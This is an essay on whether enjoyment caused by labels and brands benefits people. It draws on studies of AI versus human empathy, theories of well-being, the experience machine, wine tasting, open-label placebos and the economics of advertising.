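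The question about emotional empathy asked whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations to the person receiving the advice. Someone who gives a low score because she thinks a program wrote the text may be sensibly answering a factual question, and may not have found the advice any less comforting. Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues also reported how they themselves felt, and those reports are stronger evidence of a change in experience.

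### Choosing a human and preferring the AI's reply

People do not always choose the source whose messages they rate higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI responder, then rated truthfully labeled replies from the source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
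|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online recruits | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 online recruits | From their own lives | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Ratings are on a seven-point scale. The last column shows the AI's lead in making people feel heard, except in Study 1, where it shows the lead on a combined score from six questions about the reply. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in Studies 1 and 2. In Study 3 the researchers used human replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathic or that trained crisis responders had written, and the AI's lead shrank to about a quarter of what it had been. Much of the AI's advantage in the first two studies therefore probably came from comparing it with weak human replies.

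The preference for humans was modest. About a quarter of the participants in Studies 1 and 4 chose the AI most of the time. Study 4 is limited because participants decided which of their own situations should go to a human and which to an AI, so the two sets of replies dealt with different problems.

The result resembles the supermarket tasting, in which many shoppers expected to prefer one brand and then chose the other. Here, though, people knew the source of the replies they were rating and still gave the AI's higher scores.

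One explanation is that people wrongly predict which reply will comfort them. If that were the only reason, they should have learned from experience. In the first three studies, participants read a reply after each of their 16 or 20 choices, yet they chose humans more often over the session as a whole. Another explanation is that they wanted something the ratings barely measured. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that most of their questions invited positive judgments of the reply. On two other questions, about how connected participants felt to the responder and how authentic the reply felt, AI replies did not reliably score higher than good human replies.

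Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants were also willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when an AI could have answered at once, according to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025).

### Prejudice or concern

Yin described the lower ratings under an AI label as prejudice, saying in USC's release that her research "basically finds a bias against AI. It's useful, but they don't like it." On this reading, the message would have comforted the recipient if she hadn't disliked its source. According to the same release, people with a more positive view of AI lowered their ratings less, as we would expect if the lower ratings came from a general attitude to machines. The lower reliability ratings for medical advice labeled "AI" also suggest prejudice, since a dosage can be correct whether or not the adviser is sympathetic.

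*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude to whoever offers it. Some people distrust psychologists and so avoid therapy that would help them, but their distrust does not make the therapy worthless. A parent's care for a child also has value whatever the child thinks of it, but this example is less useful for defending AI than the therapy example, because it depends on the parent really caring.

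The other interpretation is that people are right to want to know whether anyone cared. Anat Perry, a psychologist and co-author of the nine studies, said in the British Friends' release that people prefer to feel that another human "truly understands, feels with them, and cares". A comforting message usually includes claims about its sender. "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you all day" may be true if a person wrote it, but is false if a chatbot did. Knowing the source therefore helps a reader decide whether to believe the message, even when the words are the same under both labels.

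If this reading is right, the label should matter most when a reply expresses shared feeling or care for the reader, and less when it only shows an understanding of her problem. A general dislike of AI should instead lower the ratings of all these replies. In one study, Rubin and colleagues had the AI emphasise different kinds of empathy. According to a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, people rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under both labels, but rated replies that emphasised shared feeling or care higher when they thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, in which the gap for understanding was smaller and not significant, while the other two gaps were significant. That difference in significance is only weak evidence that the gaps themselves differ.

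People may also have practical reasons to care about the sender. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports the view that human empathy matters partly because it takes time and emotional effort. Desmond Ong, another co-author of the nine studies, adds that it builds a relationship, so that a person knows whom to turn to later. This is a strong argument for a letter from a friend, which is evidence of future help as well as a kindness in itself. It can't explain much of the experimental results, because the "human" was a stranger whom participants would probably never hear from again. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes an argument that some patients must sense real feeling in a carer to get the medical benefits that researchers have linked to empathy. If so, the source could affect health as well as satisfaction.

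The evidence about effort complicates this reading. In all four of their studies, Wenger and colleagues found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Perceived effort was also correlated with feeling heard. If people value effort because it shows that someone cared, they were crediting a program that does not care and produces one reply about as easily as another. Perhaps they answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by the length and polish of the text. People can be right to want real concern even if they are bad at recognising it.

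Both readings probably describe part of the effect. The difference between messages of understanding and messages of care is the best reason to think that prejudice does not explain all of it. But even if people are right to want a sender who cares, the participants who felt better under a false "human" label did not get one, because an AI had written their replies too. Their extra comfort came from a false belief about what they cared about, so a single experiment can involve both concern for the source and a swapped label.

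### Originals and forgeries

People also care about origins when no machine is involved. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom asked people about imaginary cases in which someone duplicated an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture. They examined two reasons for valuing the original more than an identical copy. The original records a unique creative act, which they call performance, and it has been in physical contact with the artist, which they call contagion. The British Psychological Society, describing the work, explains that even a very close copy falls short on both counts.

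Paul Bloom's wider theory is that people intuitively treat objects as having a hidden essence that depends on their history. Boston Review gives the example of the last polystyrene cup Elvis Presley used, which is irreplaceable to a fan even though any cup will do for drinking.

These findings support the idea that participants in the comfort studies cared about origins, as people do in many parts of life, and did not only dislike AI. They do not establish that this concern is sensible, since Elvis left nothing in the cup that could improve a drink. *The Vanity of Small Differences*, a philosophical paper about art, argues that such effects may come from magical thinking without being plainly irrational or leading people to misjudge art.

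The creative act is easier to defend as a reason to value something than physical contact is. A painter who worked out a new way to show light achieved something that a copyist did not, even if their canvases look identical. Comfort is more like the painting than the cup, because the reader values that someone stopped and thought about her. A typed message from a friend can console her even if the friend never touched the paper.

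Newman and Bloom's participants judged the value of imaginary objects and did not report how much they enjoyed real ones. A collector might pay much more for an original but get no more pleasure from looking at it. The comfort studies are better evidence about enjoyment because people in several of them received real replies about their own lives.

### From paintings to brands

Most branded products, unlike paintings, are copies with no original. No artist made a tin of beans, and nobody at the factory had the buyer in mind. *The Mind in the Object* reports experiments that varied how an object was produced and whether its symbolic content came from a person or from software. The human source mattered for symbolic objects but not for functional or aesthetic ones. Unlike Newman and Bloom, the paper holds that neither touch nor creative performance explains its results, so psychologists have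 not settled why origins matter. But if the effect is limited to symbolic objects, concern for the source should add little to the pleasure of beans, yogurt or a headache tablet, and brand effects on such products must come mainly from belief or association.

Some branded goods have meaning for their owners. A supporter may want her football team's official shirt, and a musician may treasure a guitar because of the workshop that built it. According to Boston Review, marketing tries to connect products with people's sense of self, which would give ordinary goods more of this kind of meaning. Even in art, though, the maker has to be someone people care about. Newman says in Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* that nobody would care if he called his dirty sock art, whereas a urinal became valuable because Marcel Duchamp chose it.

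Counterfeits could help test how much a product's source affects enjoyment. Suppose a factory makes handbags for a famous brand by day and runs an unauthorised shift at night, with the same workers and the same leather. Researchers could give people bags from both shifts, explain the difference and ask how much they enjoyed using each at home, where they had nobody to impress. If people enjoyed the authorised bags more, even though both kinds looked the same and were equally well made, they would probably be responding to the source.

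Brand names also differ from signatures because companies can sell them. If the family firm in the chocolate example sold its name to a conglomerate that kept the wrapper and the recipe, a customer who cared about the family would go on enjoying the chocolate only until she heard about the sale. The nearest equivalent in private life is a friend who signs a letter of sympathy that a chatbot wrote. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected much the same of their "human" replies and found less comfort in them.

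For AI assistants, the distinction matters most when a label shows whether a person or a machine wrote the answer. The rater who gave an extra point to an answer from a well-known assistant was comparing two programs, neither of which cared about her. She might enjoy using one company's product because she approves of its conduct. Otherwise, her extra point came from what she expected of the answer, rightly or wrongly, or from the pleasure of seeing a familiar name.

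## If the enjoyment is real, is the person better off?

A host pours a cheap table wine from a famous wine's bottle. His guest enjoys it more than she would have from its own bottle, and nobody ever tells her about the switch. She paid nothing, drank no more than usual and never bought the famous wine afterwards, so only the extra pleasure is left to consider. Did it make her evening better for her? Guests like her are probably common. Burton, in *The Biology, Psychology, and Philosophy of Wine Tasting*, claims that most people will praise an ordinary table wine as balanced and complex if it comes in a bottle labelled "Grand Cru".

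Theories of well-being are about which things are good for a person in themselves, unlike money, which is good only for what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides them into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think a life goes well when it contains a good balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not just because people enjoy or want them.

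### Counting the pleasure in full

A hedonist would say that all the extra pleasure counts toward making the guest better off. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by criteria that include its intensity and duration but not its source. If the bottle makes each sip more pleasant, she gains as much as if the host had bought a wine she liked better by the same amount.

The main argument for hedonism is that what is good for someone should have some connection with what seems good to her, and pleasure seems good to nearly everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* puts it as a question: how could anything benefit me except to the extent that I enjoy it? The guest's evening fits this argument well, because the trick didn't make any of it seem worse to her.

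A hedonist can still object to the host's behaviour. In *Taste, Knowledge, and Discernment*, Korsmeyer discusses falsely labelled olive oil, which gives people wrong ideas about what good oil tastes like and so spoils their later judgments. Similarly, a guest who thinks she now knows the famous wine may be disappointed when she tastes the real one, and a hedonist would subtract that disappointment from the total. The example leaves out such harms, but in real life they are often the main reason to care about a false label.

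### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that never broke down and could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or making friends, without your knowing you were on it. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a bad mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine only makes us feel as if we have. If he is right, well-being depends on something besides how life feels from the inside. The famous bottle resembles the machine on a small scale, because it gives the guest the experience of drinking a great wine when the wine is not great.

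Some philosophers reply that people refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine learning that they had been on the machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. People who put a very high value on contact with reality should mostly have left, at least for Monaco. Dan Weijers later asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger, which also weakens the preference for a familiar life, and their answers split much more evenly than answers to Nozick's original question.

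These results weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it. In De Brigard's neutral version, slightly more than half of the students chose to give up a life they knew for one they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about enjoyment and familiarity.

Eden Lin (2016) proposed a better way to use the example, which is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One person's friends and achievements are real, and the other's are illusions produced by the machine. If the first life went better for the person living it, hedonism is false. Attachment to the familiar can't explain the judgment that it went better, because nobody has to choose whether to switch lives.

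We can apply Lin's comparison to the guest by imagining two people who enjoy a glass equally, though only one of them is drinking the famous wine. Readers who feel sure that the person with real friends is better off may well not care who has the famous wine. A person with imaginary friends lacks something that matters enormously to most people, while someone who is wrong about a label may lack nothing she cared about. So the comparison can refute hedonism as a general theory without settling much about wine.

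Hedonists also have a reply that doesn't depend on surveys. People get more pleasure from novels, games and friends when they care about them for their own sake than when they chase the pleasure directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that hedonists should use this fact to explain why the machine repels us. On this account, we have learned to value real achievements because doing so makes life more pleasant, and the feeling persists even in an imaginary case where it no longer does. This may explain the feeling, but the belief that real achievements matter could be both useful and true, so neither side has a clear advantage.

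### False pleasures

In Plato's *Philebus*, Protarchus holds that beliefs can be false but pleasures cannot. Socrates answers that just as someone can really believe something false, someone can really be pleased by something false. His example is a man who enjoys picturing himself coming into a great deal of gold that will never arrive. The guest who is delighted to be drinking a famous wine is in much the same position.

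Socrates adds that people misjudge the size of their pleasures when they compare them with pains, much as they misjudge the size of distant objects, and that they sometimes mistake the end of a pain for a pleasure. If the guest had been dreading the host's taste in wine, the label may only have ended her dread. The scanner study, in which low prices lowered ratings but high prices barely raised them, raises the same possibility.

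Protarchus has a good answer, which is that the mistake is in the guest's belief about the bottle, and the pleasure that goes with it is as pleasant as any other. Even someone who accepts that pleasures can be false needs a further argument to show that a false pleasure is worth less to the person who has it.

Fred Feldman described a form of hedonism with that feature in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He treats pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased about something. A man may be pleased that his wife loves him and that his colleagues respect him, when in fact they are all pretending. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism gives full value to pleasure taken in what is true and a reduced value to pleasure taken in what is false. In symbols,

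value = T + dF,

where T is the amount of pleasure taken in true things, F is the amount taken in false things, and d is a number below 1.

Suppose the guest would get 5 units of pleasure from the wine if it were poured from its own bottle, but gets 7 when it is poured from the famous one, and d is 0.1. If the 2 extra units are pleasure at the thought that she is drinking a famous wine, the glass is worth 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2 to her. But if the label changed the taste and she is enjoying that taste, she is pleased about something she really is experiencing, so the glass is worth the full 7. The beer experiment suggested that what people know beforehand can change the experience of drinking. When it does, even someone who discounts false pleasures should count the extra enjoyment in full.

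One difficulty is choosing d, because nothing in the idea of pleasure determines whether a false pleasure is worth a tenth of a true one or nine tenths. It is also doubtful that the view is still hedonism. If one of two equally pleasant experiences is better for a person, something besides pleasantness makes it better. Philosophers have long made a similar complaint about John Stuart Mill, who held that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is more valuable than any amount of animal pleasure.

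### Getting what she wanted

Desire theorists think the problem with the experience machine is that it leaves the would-be novelist's desire unfulfilled. She wanted to actually write a novel, and the machine only makes her feel as if she had.

On a desire theory, whether the guest is better off depends on what she wanted. If she wanted a pleasant glass of wine, she got one, partly because of the bottle. If she had always wanted to taste that particular wine, she still hasn't, and believing that she has does her no good. She may well have wanted both, in which case the host satisfied one desire and only seemed to satisfy the other. Desire theory and hedonism are most alike when the desire is for the experience itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some philosophers define pleasure as any experience that a person wants to continue, which makes hedonism hard to tell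 apart from a desire theory.

The simplest desire theory counts getting whatever a person wants now as good for them, which has implausible implications. In one example, a boy is so angry at his mother for not letting him go to a nightclub that he wants to shoot himself. Getting what he wants would clearly not be good for him. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life deals with this case, but not with Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure, costs nothing and produces a strong desire for more every morning. An addict with a steady supply satisfies a strong desire every day, but almost nobody would envy him. Advertising can have a milder version of this effect. If a campaign makes a teenager long for a certain pair of trainers and she then gets them, it is not obvious that she is better off than a teenager who never wanted them.

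One remedy is to give more weight to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. But people can form those desires in ignorance. A man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a gardener outside the monastery would be like. Many desire theorists therefore count only what someone would want if they knew the relevant facts.

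Under the informed version, the guest is qualified to judge the pleasure only if she knows everything, including that the wine was cheap, but she might then no longer enjoy it. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. One informed guest might well say, "Let her enjoy it," while another might say that she would hate to be tricked. Neither answer seems confused, so the theory gives different results for different guests.

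Being fully informed doesn't guarantee sensible desires either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and others take the case as a reason to reject the theory.

A more general objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people usually want things because they think they are good, rather than thinking they are good because they want them. The guest wanted to taste the famous wine because she assumed it was excellent. Most people in large blind tastings do not like expensive wines any better, so the real bottle might have satisfied her desire without pleasing her any more than a cheap one. It is hard to see what good satisfying the desire would then have done her.

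### Goods on a list

An objective-list theorist starts from a list of things that benefit people, which usually includes pleasure and goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. The guest gains some pleasure and a false belief about what is in her glass. Being wrong about one bottle is a very small loss of knowledge, so on most lists the pleasure would outweigh it. The result could be different if the list includes appreciating excellence, because the guest admires a greatness that the wine doesn't have and so isn't appreciating it.

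Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. A list theorist can accept the charge and say that an elitist theory may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise, on which certain goods benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. On this view, a bored guest who drinks the real wine without noticing it doesn't get the benefit of appreciating a great wine, because she doesn't enjoy it. Our guest doesn't get that benefit either, because the wine our guest enjoys isn't great.

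These three families are a convenient way to sort the theories, but not every theory fits neatly into one. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's scheme and offers a broader one. Feldman's view is a good example of why a broader scheme might be useful, because it adds a truth requirement to a theory of pleasure.

### Is knowledge part of tasting?

All of this assumes we can separate the guest's enjoyment from her beliefs. Philosophers who write about wine disagree about whether that is possible. Kent Bach thinks it largely is. In a passage that appears in Food and Wine Aesthetics' *Does Wine Knowledge Make Wine Taste Better?* (2012), he compares taste with sight. A person with normal vision can tell apart about ten million colours without training, and Bach asks why flavours should be different. He thinks being able to describe a wine is nice, but a drinker doesn't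 need to do so to taste or like it.

Dwight Furrow, who writes the blog, objects that this doesn't match his own experience. When he began to drink wine, he tasted pleasant grape flavor, some acidity and some astringency, but not the peaches and cloves described in the tasting notes. He found them after he learned to expect them. He suggests that the strong taste of grape masks everything else, and that knowing what to look for helps the drinker set it aside.

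Jonathan Cohen, replying to Furrow, pointed out that noticing a flavour is different from being able to detect it. Artists and designers are no better than anyone else at telling whether two colours shown side by side differ, although having more colour words helps people remember colours. Similarly, the young Furrow may have been able to tell two wines apart by their hint of clove without registering clove as a separate flavour. Bach replied, in the comments on Food and Wine Aesthetics' *More on the Benefits of Wine Knowledge* (2012), that he agreed with much of this. He doubts the value of facts about regions and producers, as opposed to practice at tasting. Knowing what to look for might help a drinker notice a subtle flavour, he added, but might also make her miss an equally subtle one that she did not expect.

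In *The Objectivity of Tastes and Tasting*, Barry Smith gives knowledge a larger role. He separates the taste of a wine, which is a property of the wine, from a drinker's experience of it. Someone who has just brushed her teeth is in a poor position to taste a Meursault, but nobody thinks the wine has changed. A first impression can therefore be wrong, and Smith says that some wines are "false and seductive" and disappoint under further attention. Knowledge can also improve the experience. A drinker who expects Viognier to resemble Chardonnay may dislike its bitterness, but she may come to enjoy it once she learns that the bitterness is part of the grape's typical apricot-kernel taste.

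*What Jancis Robinson Didn't Know May Have Helped Her* (2019), a paper in *Erkenntnis*, argues that wine knowledge may also stop people from tasting what is actually in the glass, by biasing their perception. In *Questions of Taste*, a review of two collections of essays by philosophers and wine professionals, Machamer complains that no contributor discusses the fact that even experienced tasters rank wines more highly when they wrongly believe them to be expensive. In a talk that Goode reports in *Philosophy and wine*, Bach was at least open about assuming that expectations and outside influences play no part in tasting, an assumption Goode calls "rather shaky".

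A more useful idea for the guest, from Bach's own replies, is that we should separate effects on what someone tastes from effects on what she thinks she tastes. He gives knowledge of price and producer as notorious examples of things that affect what she thinks she tastes. The famous bottle could have either effect. It might make her drink slowly and pay attention, so that she finds a faint taste of cherry that was already in the cheap wine. Or she might believe she is tasting great complexity when she is not.

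In principle, the host could find out which had happened. Prospect's *Great wine has no meaning* describes the drinker's knowledge as a source of expectations that tasting can "confirm or undermine". The host could later pour the same wine from a plain jug, beside another wine without the cherry flavour, and ask her to pick out the one she had described. If she could, the false label had led her to notice a flavour that was really there. On Smith's account, a false belief would then have helped her taste the wine better, and even a strict objective-list theorist could recognise that as a benefit.

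### Where the theories agree

The guest's pleasure comes from a false belief. Brand-induced enjoyment can also come from true belief, association or concern for the source, as the previous section described. The table gives the likely view of each kind of theorist, assuming nothing else in the person's life changes.

| Theorist | True belief | False belief | Association | Source, if genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
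| Hedonist | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Truth-adjusted hedonist | Benefit | Reduced, where she is pleased about something false | Benefit | Benefit |
| Actual-desire theorist | Benefit, if she gets what she wanted | Benefit only if she wanted the pleasure itself | Benefit, if she wants such pleasures | Benefit, if her wish concerns her own life |
| Informed-desire theorist | Benefit, if she would still want it with full information | Depends on whether she would want it knowing the cause | Usually a benefit | Benefit, if the wish survives information |
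| Objective-list theorist | Benefit | Small benefit, less the harm of being wrong | Benefit | Benefit, perhaps more than the pleasure alone |

In ordinary cases, everyone agrees that enjoyment based on a true belief makes a person better off. A parent who rightly trusts her child's car seat feels relief that she wants and has reason to feel, though the seat's safety matters much more than the relief.

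They mostly agree about association too, as with the grandmother's biscuits, because it involves no mistake. Their reasons differ, since a hedonist cares only that the feeling is pleasant and a desire theorist cares that the person wants it. An informed-desire theorist might make an exception for associations that a company built on purpose. For example, a smoker who connects cigarettes with freedom after years of advertisements might not want that connection if she understood where it came from.

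Hedonists and most other theorists can agree that you benefit when you enjoy something more because of its source, as long as the source is genuine. WGBH's *Is Wine Tasting Junk Science* (2014) asks whether you could pick out your beloved from twenty other people in a blind kissing test, and argues that failing would not show that your preference was made up. It says that what makes a kiss special "is not just a sensation". A hedonist can agree that the kiss is nicer when you know who is kissing you. But if a stranger takes your beloved's place in the dark and you feel the same pleasure, a hedonist has to count that pleasure as a full benefit, and most other theorists would not.

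Desire theorists have a particular difficulty with buyers who care about who made a product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that many preferences are about other people, justice or tradition rather than the person who holds them. Someone who buys from a firm because it treats its workers well may get what she wants, but perhaps only the workers benefit.

The serious disagreement is therefore about false beliefs and counterfeit sources, which also involve a false belief. In both cases, it would help to know whether the person would still want the enjoyment if she knew the truth. There are two practical ways to ask this.

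### The disclosure test

The disclosure test is whether the enjoyment lasts after the person learns what caused it. The host could tell his guest about the bottle and see whether she still likes the wine. If her extra pleasure came only from believing the wine was famous, it should disappear, but if it came from paying closer attention to the wine, it might remain.

The best evidence that an effect can persist when people are told what causes it comes from medicine. In an open-label placebo trial, researchers give patients a dummy pill and tell them that it is one. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues ran such a trial, *Placebos without Deception* (2010), with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome. Half took the pills and half took nothing, but both groups had the same contact with the staff. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.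 A larger trial by Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021) compared open-label dummy pills with dummy pills given double-blind. Patients in both groups did better than those given no pill, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

Belief may still have played a part. Kaptchuk's team told patients that placebo pills had produced real improvement in earlier studies and that the body can respond to them automatically, so the patients knew the pills were inert but had a reason to expect them to work. Patients also reported their own symptoms, and those without pills knew they were missing the treatment. Even so, the results show that people can feel better without a false belief about what they are swallowing.

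Those patients knew the truth from the start, whereas the guest would learn it afterwards. An experiment by Scott Schafer, Luana Colloca and Tor Wager (2015) comes closer to her case. They put an inert cream on people's skin and secretly lowered the heat of a painful stimulus whenever the cream was on, so that it seemed to work. Some people had one session and others had four. The researchers then revealed that the cream was inert. It still relieved pain in the people who had four sessions, but not in those who had one.

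This result makes the disclosure test harder to interpret. The long-trained participants no longer held the false belief, but they still responded because repetition had trained a response that didn't depend on it. In the same way, a person might start to enjoy an expensive painkiller or coffee because of a false claim, and after a few years the packaging alone could be enough to please her. She would then still enjoy the product after learning that the claim was false, even though a deception had produced the enjoyment.

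Enjoyment can also survive disclosure without the person wanting it. If the smoker learns exactly how the advertisements worked on her, she may find that a cigarette still feels like freedom and wish it didn't. A hedonist would say that the pleasure itself is good for her and that the problem is the damage to her lungs. Most desire theorists would add that her wish to be rid of the feeling counts directly against its value to her.

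The test can also err in the other direction, because telling people the truth can spoil a harmless pleasure. The pub customers' liking for beer with vinegar depended on their not knowing what was in it, but the taste they liked was really there. Telling people about the vinegar introduced its own label effect. The news mattered much less after drinking than before, so the same enjoyment could pass or fail depending on when the researchers told them. Many ordinary pleasures would fail for a similar reason. A conjuring trick is less fun once someone explains it, but nobody thinks the audience was worse off for enjoying it.

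If the host confesses a year later, the guest may be angry, and her memory of the evening may sour. A hedonist would call that a new harm that doesn't make the original pleasure any less good. A desire theorist might say that if she wanted the famous wine, she missed out that evening and only learned of it later. Both views predict her disappointment, so the disclosure test can't show which is right. The test is better evidence of what an enjoyment depends on than of how much it is worth.

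### Reflective endorsement

The other approach is to ask the person whether she approves of her preference after considering how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences quotes one account of good reflection, Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered preferences", which are those a person would have if she thought the matter through calmly and clearly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This approach distinguishes the smoker, who keeps her enjoyment after disclosure but doesn't approve of it, from the audience at a conjuring trick, who can be glad to have been fooled.

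The entry adds that someone's ideally considered preferences are hard to work out. Nobody reflects under ideal conditions, so somebody has to decide whose actual reflection comes close enough. If other people decide which of a person's preferences are important to her welfare, they risk imposing their own values on her, but she may not know enough to decide alone.

Her views may also change as she learns. Suppose the guest, who likes the cheap wine from the famous bottle and dislikes Viognier, takes a wine course. Afterwards she loves Viognier and finds the cheap wine dull, whatever bottle it comes from. On Smith's account, her later self has better judgment because she perceives more of what is in the glass. But she may also have picked up the wine trade's prejudices, a danger that *What Jancis Robinson Didn't Know May Have Helped Her* describes. She has also lost the enjoyment she used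 to get from a cheap wine. Each self approves of her own taste and could reasonably say that the other is in no position to judge it.

It seems fairest to let the earlier and later selves each judge her own enjoyment, unless one can point to a mistake that the other would admit. The earlier self would have to admit a mistake if the later self said, "You mistook this for a Grand Cru", but not if she only said, "You liked simple wines", because that is a difference in taste.

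Joe Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021) suggests questions that would make such reflection less vague. They are meant to separate choices that express a person's values from choices she makes under pressure or as a means to something else. An interviewer would ask her for her reasons, and then how she would feel if those reasons no longer applied. Someone who watches the road only to avoid a crash would happily let a machine do it, but someone who is honest with her friends because she thinks honesty is part of friendship would still want to be honest, even if she could get the same benefits without it.

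These questions could distinguish between people who buy a famous wine for different reasons. If a buyer would stop caring about the name once her guests stopped noticing it, she wanted their good opinion. If she would still want to drink that wine alone because she admires the family who make it, the name is connected with something she values. Edelman admits that the method requires more introspection and eloquence than recording what people choose, and that the answers are much harder to verify. It would also favor articulate people. A man who just likes his usual beer might not be able to say why, and that would be a poor reason to conclude that he doesn't really benefit.

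Reflection also has a frame, because someone has to put the question into words. The host could tell his guest, "I tricked you into enjoying a cheap wine," or "The bottle helped you to get more out of a modest wine." Both are true, and she might well approve of her enjoyment under one description and not the other. De Brigard's students were reflecting on the value of reality itself, and their answers depended heavily on which life he told them was waiting outside. If a frame can change what people enjoy, it can also change whether they approve of having enjoyed it. Reflecting again wouldn't avoid this, because the new question would also have to be worded in some way.

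Any wording frames the question, but an interviewer can use more than one. Suppose 100 guests consider both descriptions on different days. Sixty approve of the enjoyment both times, 15 object both times, and 25 change their answer with the wording. The interviewer can report that between 60% and 85% approve, depending on the wording, but should not claim to know what the 25 really think. They may have no settled view, which is not surprising for something as minor as a glass of wine.

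The guest who never finds out is still a problem, because asking her about the switched bottle would reveal the switch. But the host could have asked her in advance. Some placebo researchers similarly warn volunteers that a study involves deception and explain it only at the end. A guest who agrees that her host may sometimes switch the bottles has approved of the practice without losing the pleasure of any particular glass. If she says she would hate it, he has a good reason to stop, even though a hedonist would still count every glass she enjoyed as a benefit.

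## How do economists and lawyers count the value of a brand?

Economists usually measure what someone gains from a purchase without defining well-being. They take the most the buyer would have paid and subtract the price. If a shopper would pay up to $8 for a jar of coffee that costs $5, she gains $3, which economists call her consumer surplus. This works well while her tastes stay the same. But suppose an advertisement makes her willing to pay $10. Either the coffee is now worth $2 more to her, or the advertisement has misled her about coffee that is still worth $8, and her spending looks the same in both cases.

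*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) sorts economists' views by why they think people respond to advertising. On the persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, advertisements change people's tastes and create loyalty to products that are not really different. On the informative view, which the Chicago School developed in the 1960s, advertisements help people find out what is for sale. Even an advertisement that contains no facts may be a useful clue to a product's quality. Phillip Nelson argued that a firm gains most from reminding people of its product if they liked it the first time, so heavy advertising suggests a good product. However, Bagwell finds no strong support for a general link between advertising and quality. On the complementary view, people consume the advertisement itself along with the product.

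### Old tastes or new ones?

Anyone who thinks that advertising changes tastes has to decide whether to judge the result by the old tastes or the new ones. Braithwaite used the old ones in 1928. By that standard, a monopolist's advertising harms customers unless it lowers the price, because it leads them to pay more for things than they are "truly" worth. But it isn't clear why a person's earlier tastes should be the standard, since people also come to like olives and opera. If we use the new tastes instead, a campaign that changes people's tastes helps set the standard by which it is judged.

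Dixit and Norman (1978) argued in *Advertising and Welfare* that the choice often makes little difference, because there is too much advertising by either standard. In an invented example, a company sells 1,000 jars of coffee a week at $5 each, and each jar costs $3 to make. Spending another $195 on advertising lets it sell 1,050 jars at $5.10. This raises its earnings from $2,000 to $2,205, a gain of $10 after paying for the extra advertising. But customers now pay 10 cents more for each of the 1,000 jars they would have bought anyway, or $100 in total. Together, the company and its customers lose about $90.

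The choice of tastes affects only the 50 extra jars. By the new tastes, these are worth slightly more than people paid for them, which reduces the loss to $87.50 if demand follows a straight line. By the old tastes, they are worth slightly less, and the loss is $97.50. For a small increase in advertising that raises the price, Dixit and Norman's result is approximately

change in welfare = change in profit − (original sales × rise in price),

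where welfare means profit plus consumer surplus. A company that wants the highest profit keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point the formula gives a negative number, so a bit less advertising would have been better overall. Dixit and Norman found that the case against advertising became stronger when they moved from a single seller to markets with several.

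Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected in a comment on the article. As Bagwell describes their position, the calculation should include advertising's direct effect on consumers. Dixit and Norman apply the same tastes before and after the campaign. When they use the new tastes, they treat the first 1,000 jars as if people had always valued them that highly, so they don't count any benefit from making people like the coffee more. In the example, demand rose as if each jar had become worth 20 cents more to its buyer. If people really do enjoy those 1,000 jars 20 cents more, the campaign created another $200 of value, and the loss of $87.50 becomes a gain of $112.50.

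That $200 is brand-induced enjoyment, so the dispute depends on whether labels change what people experience. If the campaign only made customers willing to pay more for the same pleasure, Dixit and Norman were right to leave the $200 out. If it made the coffee taste better, as knowing about the vinegar seems to have made the beer taste worse, leaving out the $200 ignores the main thing customers got for their money.

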